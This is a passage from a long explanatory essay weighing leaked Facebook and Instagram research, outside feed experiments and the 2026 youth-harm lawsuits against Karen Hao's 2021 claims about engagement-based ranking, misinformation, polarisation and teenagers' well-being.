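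The survey of 100,000 people, which Fairplay dates to spring 2020 and the Journal apparently to 2021, came closer to measuring what the app showed them. Researchers matched the answers with company records of how long people spent in each part of Instagram, how many likes they saw on posts and how many of those posts came from celebrities. Users who saw more celebrities in the main feed compared themselves unfavourably more often. In Stories, where posts disappear after a day, the relationship was reversed, and the researchers thought this was because Stories are less polished. These correlations don't establish that seeing celebrities caused the comparisons, because a girl who already worries about her looks may choose to follow more models.

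In March 2021 the researchers recommended that Instagram show people less celebrity content about fashion, beauty and relationships, and more content from close friends. Instagram could have tested this change to its ranking. A colleague objected, "Isn't that what IG is mostly about?", meaning the lives of the photogenic few. The case for the change was also uncertain, because the small body-image study of 2020 had found that friends' posts affected social comparison more than celebrities' posts did, even though users saw fewer posts from friends. Fairplay's summaries of the six published studies mention no test of the change.

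### Project Daisy

Instagram ran an experiment on a possible cause other than ranking. Teenagers had told focus groups that "like" counts made them anxious, so in Project Daisy the company hid the counts. "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," employees wrote in a slide for Zuckerberg in 2020. Hiding the counts did reduce negative social comparison by about 2%, according to Fairplay's summary. Wells and colleagues report that Facebook still introduced hidden counts as an option in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared.

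Daisy is a good reason to be careful with all the surveys. Teenagers said like counts caused them distress, but their well-being did not measurably change when Instagram hid the counts. This doesn't show that the ranking models were harmless, because Daisy didn't change which posts people saw.

### The Explore page and test accounts

Many of the things teenagers complained about, such as filtered selfies and posts of only people's best moments, would also appear in a chronological feed of the same accounts. Ranking has much more influence on the Explore page, which the software fills with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Wells and colleagues report that internal researchers warned in March 2020 that Explore can send users deep into harmful content. This is the most direct link between ranking and harm in the leaked Instagram studies.

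The research offers only thin evidence about Explore. The Journal quotes the same research as saying that aspects of Instagram "create a perfect storm", a phrase Fairplay finds in the 2020 body-image study, which had a single focus group of 15 and ten diarists. The researchers had picked the focus group for low self-esteem and poor body image. These girls are credible witnesses to what they saw, and others have described the same thing. Lindsay Dubin, who was 19, told the Journal that after she searched for workouts, Explore filled up with weight-loss photographs and advice on what to eat. But the study methods Fairplay lists do not include checking Explore's recommendations against company records.

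Test accounts avoid part of this problem, because an invented user has no moods or history. Haugen had told senators that Facebook's staff used such accounts and were led from healthy recipes to anorexia content. Senator Blumenthal's office reached similar content by starting from accounts about dieting. In December 2022 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported on an internal test in which an Instagram employee posed as a 13-year-old girl looking for diet tips. Instagram led her to graphic content and recommended accounts that promoted anorexia. All three tests show that the software can lead users to such content, but not how often it does.

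In October 2025, Reuters reported on a later internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined posts from their feeds. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the posts were close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% among the rest. Meta's researchers said they could not establish causality, because unhappy teenagers may seek out such posts.

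Engagement-based ranking plays a part under either explanation. If the posts make girls unhappy, the ranking is showing them those posts. If unhappy girls linger on the posts, a model that predicts engagement will show them more, much as one of Karen Hao's sources described for users who engage with melancholy posts.

### What happens when people quit

Experiments can show whether the app as a whole makes people feel worse. In the largest, published in 2025 by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, more than 15,000 adult Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election. One group stayed off for six weeks and the other for only the first week. The six-week group scored 0.041 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In an exploratory breakdown, women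 under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. A parallel Facebook experiment found a slightly larger gain, 0.060 standard deviations, mostly among people over 35.

So quitting helps a little on average. The breakdown by age fits the internal surveys, but the experiment had no participants under 18, and the age comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs further testing.

Meta ran its own experiment, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, according to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and, according to the filings, said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its methods were flawed.

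The objection is reasonable, because people who know they have quit may report what they expect to feel. Allcott's experiments have the same weakness. The objection would be more persuasive if Meta had published the results and run a better study. These experiments also cannot show how much of the effect comes from ranking, because quitting removes the ranking, the selfies, the messages from friends and the hours spent all at once.

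### The trials of 2026

The filings on Project Mercury came from a large group of federal lawsuits over harm to minors, but the first verdicts came in state courts, in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

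A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health. A judge later added $567 million to pay for remedies, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. He also ordered a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, according to the First Amendment site of MTSU, a university in Tennessee.

A jury in a negligence case decides whether a company's carelessness probably contributed to one person's injury, a much narrower question than how Instagram affects teenagers in general. The New Mexico verdict depended largely on what Meta told the public. The leaked studies are strong evidence in that case, whatever their statistical faults, because they record what Meta's staff had reported to their managers. Neither verdict singled out ranking. In the next Los Angeles case, the two plaintiffs blamed features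 such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

That case ended without a verdict. Meta settled with both young women in October, and Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection in early November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The first school district due for trial had settled too. As of early December 2026, Meta's appeal is pending and thousands of other lawsuits remain.

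The biggest case began in Oakland in August, when four states took Meta to trial before an advisory jury and a federal judge, who would make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The states' investigation had followed the Journal's 2021 reporting. About a week into the trial, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge therefore never ruled on whether Instagram had harmed teenagers.

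The terms Ortutay describes include a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours, and controls on material about eating disorders and self-harm. The content controls limit what the ranking models may show teenagers but don't change the models' goal of predicting engagement. Meta also agreed to limit "like" counts, which it had already hidden in Project Daisy without improving users' measured well-being.

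## Which of Karen Hao's earlier claims did the disclosures support?

Karen Hao's investigation began in the spring of 2020, when Facebook's communications director for AI asked whether she wanted a closer look at the company's work. She chose to write about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through Facebook's products and by then led its Responsible AI team. A year later, in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) concluded that his team's work was largely irrelevant to Facebook's worst problems, and that the company's leaders had weakened or halted fixes because they wanted growth.

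Hao interviewed Quiñonero many times by video, with a press officer on the call in every session she describes. She also spoke to executives, outside experts, and current and former employees, many of whom would talk only anonymously. The most damaging internal documents in her article came from earlier stories in The Wall Street Journal. One was a 2016 presentation that included the statement "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools".

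| Hao's claim in March 2021 | How it stands after the leak |
|---|---|
| 1. Models that maximise engagement favour misinformation and extremism | Supported for misinformation, less so for extremism |
| 2. Facebook discards models that cost too much engagement, and leaders halted fixes | Partly supported: some fixes went ahead |
| 3. These models make users more polarised | Complicated: the documents describe parties and publishers changing what they post |
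| 4. Facebook fed melancholy users more melancholy posts | Partly supported, by research on Instagram |
| 5. Policy staff blocked misinformation models that affected conservatives more | Partly supported: Haugen confirmed that policy staff had to agree to launches |
| 6. Responsible AI was confined to bias, and no team had a mandate to limit misinformation through ranking | Complicated: integrity staff were testing such changes |

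Hao's sources spoke before the leak, so they weren't repeating it. Her article may have influenced Haugen, who did much of her copying in the weeks after it appeared. Hao's reporting and the disclosures also both come largely from critical insiders describing the same company's research. Agreement between them is good evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed and told their managers, but much weaker evidence that the researchers were right.

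On the day Haugen testified, Hao's *The Facebook whistleblower says its algorithms are dangerous. Here's why* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) set passages from her March article beside the testimony. Some of the agreement between the two comes from repeated evidence. For example, the comparison includes the 2016 presentation again, which had come from the Wall Street Journal, the newspaper that later received Haugen's documents.

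### Misinformation and extremism

The leak supports the first claim best where Facebook changed its ranking formula and measured the effect. When it reduced downstream MSI, the credit for chains of reshares, less false content spread. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a similar result from an outside experiment. Researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months around the 2020 election, and those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also saw more uncivil content, according to a summary quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. That result does not fit easily with Facebook's internal finding that toxicity was especially common among reshares.

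The evidence for "extremism" is weaker. The 64% figure concerns the software that suggests groups to join, which is separate from News Feed ranking, and it can't show how many of those people would have found the groups anyway. Hao also cites a chart that Zuckerberg published in late 2018, in which posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. She attributes the pattern to the algorithms, but the chart would look much the same if people reacted more to such posts however Facebook ordered them.

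In September 2021 Hao reported on another internal document, by the data scientist Jeff Allen, in MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook*. Troll farms are organised groups that post provocative material, often propaganda, to build large audiences. Allen's report dates from October 2019. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Facebook’s fake, troll-farm Christians* (2021), a blog post that reproduces long extracts from Hao's article, gives his main figures:

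- About 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences were run from Kosovo and Macedonia.
- Together they reached 140 million US users a month, against 100 million for Walmart's page.
- 75% of those users had never followed any of the pages.
- Troll farms ran all 15 of the top pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans.

Most of the people behind these pages wanted money. They copied posts that had already gone viral, because Facebook didn't penalise unoriginal content. Allen wrote that they drifted towards misinformation and divisive politics because those got more engagement. According to Sydney Business Insights' *Facebook a trolls paradise*, he proposed that Facebook score pages by how often other good pages cite them, an idea borrowed from Google.

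The 75% figure means that most of the audience had never followed these pages, but some may have seen a post because a friend commented on it or reshared it. The same percentage for ordinary pages of that size would make the figure easier to interpret. It is also based on the number of people reached, which includes anyone who saw even one copied post in a month. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, a later study, found that 49 deceptive networks reached at least 36.8 million American adults on Facebook, or about 15% of its active adult users. This doesn't contradict Allen's figure, because he counted different pages a year earlier. Facebook said it had since taken "aggressive enforcement actions" against such groups, though MIT Technology Review found five of the pages still active just before publication.

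Allen's report may not be independent of Haugen. MIT Technology Review obtained it from an unnamed former employee who had not worked on it, a description that fits Haugen and thousands of other people.

Evidence from outside the company complicates the first claim most seriously. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. On both platforms, these users saw more untrustworthy content than users with the normal ranking, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

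Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made 63 temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the experiment did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranked feed. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the emergency changes could have had an effect.

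The ranked feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. A rough correction that undoes a 24% fall raises this to about 78, still 22% below the chronological feed. The two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently, so the number is only a guide, but the emergency changes probably don't explain the whole gap.

This is compatible with the leak, because Facebook's feed mixed engagement predictions with demotions. William Brady of Northwestern University led an experiment on the social network Bluesky that tested something closer to engagement ranking alone. In it, 2,000 American partisans spent eight weeks with one of three feeds during the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content. According to notes on the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions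 during a national election*, toxic content was 13 to 17% higher than in a chronological feed, and moral outrage was up to 79% higher after the election. So Hao's claim holds up fairly well for the engagement part of Facebook's formula. Whether it holds for the whole News Feed depends on how well the demotions work.

### What a fix was allowed to cost

Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, is a named source for Hao's account of how Facebook tests models. If a new model reduced engagement too much in a test, the team discarded it. Hao also recounts the Journal's report that a task force formed in 2017 under the chief product officer, Chris Cox, found that reducing polarisation would lower engagement. The task force called some of its ideas "antigrowth", and most of them did not go ahead.

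The April 2020 memo's condition that there be no "material tradeoff" closely fits Gade's description. But Facebook did launch other fixes, including cutting downstream MSI for political and health posts, setting the weight of "angry" to zero, and using a weakened version of the "bad for the world" model. It seems that a fix could go ahead if it didn't reduce engagement too much.

That does limit safety work, but it doesn't go as far as Hao's statement that everything Facebook does flows from "Zuckerberg’s relentless desire for growth". The emergency changes of 2020 are another exception to her statement, at least while they lasted. Bagchi and colleagues note that some employees say Facebook revoked them in the interest of growth. Like Hao's evidence, this is staff describing their leaders' motives, and it should get about the same weight.

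### Do the models polarise users?

For the third claim, Hao relied mainly on a former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 and spoke anonymously. He said his team ran "study after study" in which models that maximise engagement increased polarisation. He said the team tracked how users' positions changed, and that "over time they measurably become more polarized". Hao gives no sample, effect size or comparison group. Without a comparison group, researchers could not separate the effect of ranking from that of an election campaign.

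The complaints about MSI from European parties and BuzzFeed describe a change in what people post, rather than in what they believe. A voter can see nastier posts for a year without changing her views.

Several experiments have tested the effect on readers, and the first results, from the 2020 election, were all null. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, three months of a chronological feed did not significantly change how far apart users were on issues or how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation). In a second, removing reshares had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a third experiment, in which researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no change in any of eight measures of attitudes.

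All three experiments took place in cooperation with Meta and during the emergency changes. If those changes made the ordinary feed less inflammatory than usual, the experiments would understate its usual effect. That possibility makes the null result less certain, but it is not evidence that the feed usually has an effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) raise a better objection in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study they ran without the platform's help. In summer 2023 they paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Switching it off for people who had previously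 used the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

An experiment that only switches ranking off, as in 2020, can therefore miss an effect that has already happened. The study makes it more plausible that feed algorithms change political opinions, but affective polarisation did not change significantly in either direction, so it does not support what Hao's researcher said about polarisation itself. It also tested X in 2023, which was a different company from Facebook with a different algorithm.

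Experiments that target particular kinds of posts have found effects on hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, after three days of observation (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw far fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder.

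This shows that the feed's content can affect how people feel about opponents, at least for a week, but not that engagement-based ranking selects the hostile posts. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far. For six months, the researchers assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, which mostly promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.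 By the researchers' figures, that equals two or three years of the gap's long-run growth in the United States, but it is still small. They found no effect on support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change to the platform itself could have a larger effect. It would also somewhat reduce use of Facebook, where active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day, or about 22 seconds, with the extension.

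None of these experiments can detect what the Polish and Spanish parties described, because users in every group read posts by the same politicians. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the experiment by Guess and colleagues. The leak therefore contains weak evidence about an effect that experiments with individual users miss. The same paper found that Twitter users thought worse of their political opponents immediately after reading tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had picked. The anonymous researcher described personalised feeds making users more extreme, but the experiments have found that this effect is small or absent.

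### Melancholy posts

Hao's fourth claim comes from the same anonymous researcher, who said that users who tended to post or engage with melancholy content could easily spiral into ever more negative material. His team proposed that for these users the models should stop maximising only engagement. By his account, leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement, and employees learned to drop such projects. A Facebook spokesperson said she could not find any documentation of the proposal.

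He contrasted this with a project that leaders did push, a model to identify people about to kill themselves on live video. The model required no change to ranking and barely affected engagement. He called the project "more of a PR stunt". Facebook disputed that and said the project had increased the number of wellness checks, but released no data on how accurate the predictions were.

The internal warning about Instagram's Explore page and the results from test accounts make the pattern he described more believable, though they concern a different app and mostly a different problem, body image. They don't confirm that anyone made the proposal he described or that a leader rejected it. He also described the proposal as a response to a risk of worsening people's mood, and finding out whether more melancholy posts actually deepen depression would require a separate experiment.

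### What policy staff meant by fairness

Hao's fifth claim is about the team led by Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president of global public policy and its most senior Republican. A former researcher told her that Kaplan's staff reviewed misinformation models for their effect on conservative users, and stopped a model if it affected conservatives more than liberals. He said one of the models they stopped detected false medical claims, and that anti-vaccine campaigns had been reaching clearly fewer people because of it.

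The dispute is over what "fair" means. Suppose two groups each share 1,000 articles, of which 100 are false in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that catches 80% of false articles flags 80 from the first group and 40 from the second. This is fair under the Responsible AI team's written guidance, because the groups differ in how much misinformation they share. If policy staff insist on equal numbers of flagged articles, engineers can either let another 40 false articles through from the first group or flag 40 more articles from the second, at least 30 of which would be true.

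A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern and said similar cases in the press were individual instances that reporters had mischaracterised. The spokesperson declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Hao later corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used the Responsible AI team's software, but kept the claim that his staff had used it.

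Haugen said that policy staff had to agree to a change before it launched. This supports the claim by Hao's source that Kaplan's team had such power, but it doesn't establish how the team used it. Hao's only witness in the anti-vaccine case was anonymous and had been on the losing side, though the newspaper reports she cites about other cases make his account more credible.

### The Responsible AI team's remit

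Quiñonero's team began in April 2018 as the Society and AI Lab, with five people and a broad brief to study how Facebook's algorithms affected society. One early idea was to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them by default. In August, President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero three weeks later, and AI bias became the team's top priority.

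Hao thinks the company chose this focus to protect its growth from regulation. A spokesperson answered, "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." The timing is consistent with both explanations.

The team's main product was Fairness Flow, software that measures a model's accuracy separately for different groups of people. An engineer could use it to check whether a speech-recognition model makes more mistakes with some accents. Facebook did not require its News Feed or advertising teams to use it. Quiñonero all but confirmed the team's narrow focus to Hao, so that claim did not depend on leaked documents. When she asked why his team had not looked at changing ranking to reduce misinformation and extremism, he said that was other teams' job and that it was "not feasible" for his own to study everything.

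Hao also wrote that no other team had a mandate to do it, after checking a full list of Facebook's integrity initiatives. Facebook's spokesperson replied that the work was spread across teams with the relevant expertise. The leak supports the spokesperson on this point, because Anna Stepanov's team, the data scientists who tested new emoji weights and the staff who planned the reshare trial were all working on changes to ranking. Hao's October article still described integrity teams as training models only to detect bad content, which is too narrow a description of their work.

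She would be right if "mandate" means the authority to launch a change, since Stepanov's team still needed Zuckerberg's permission.
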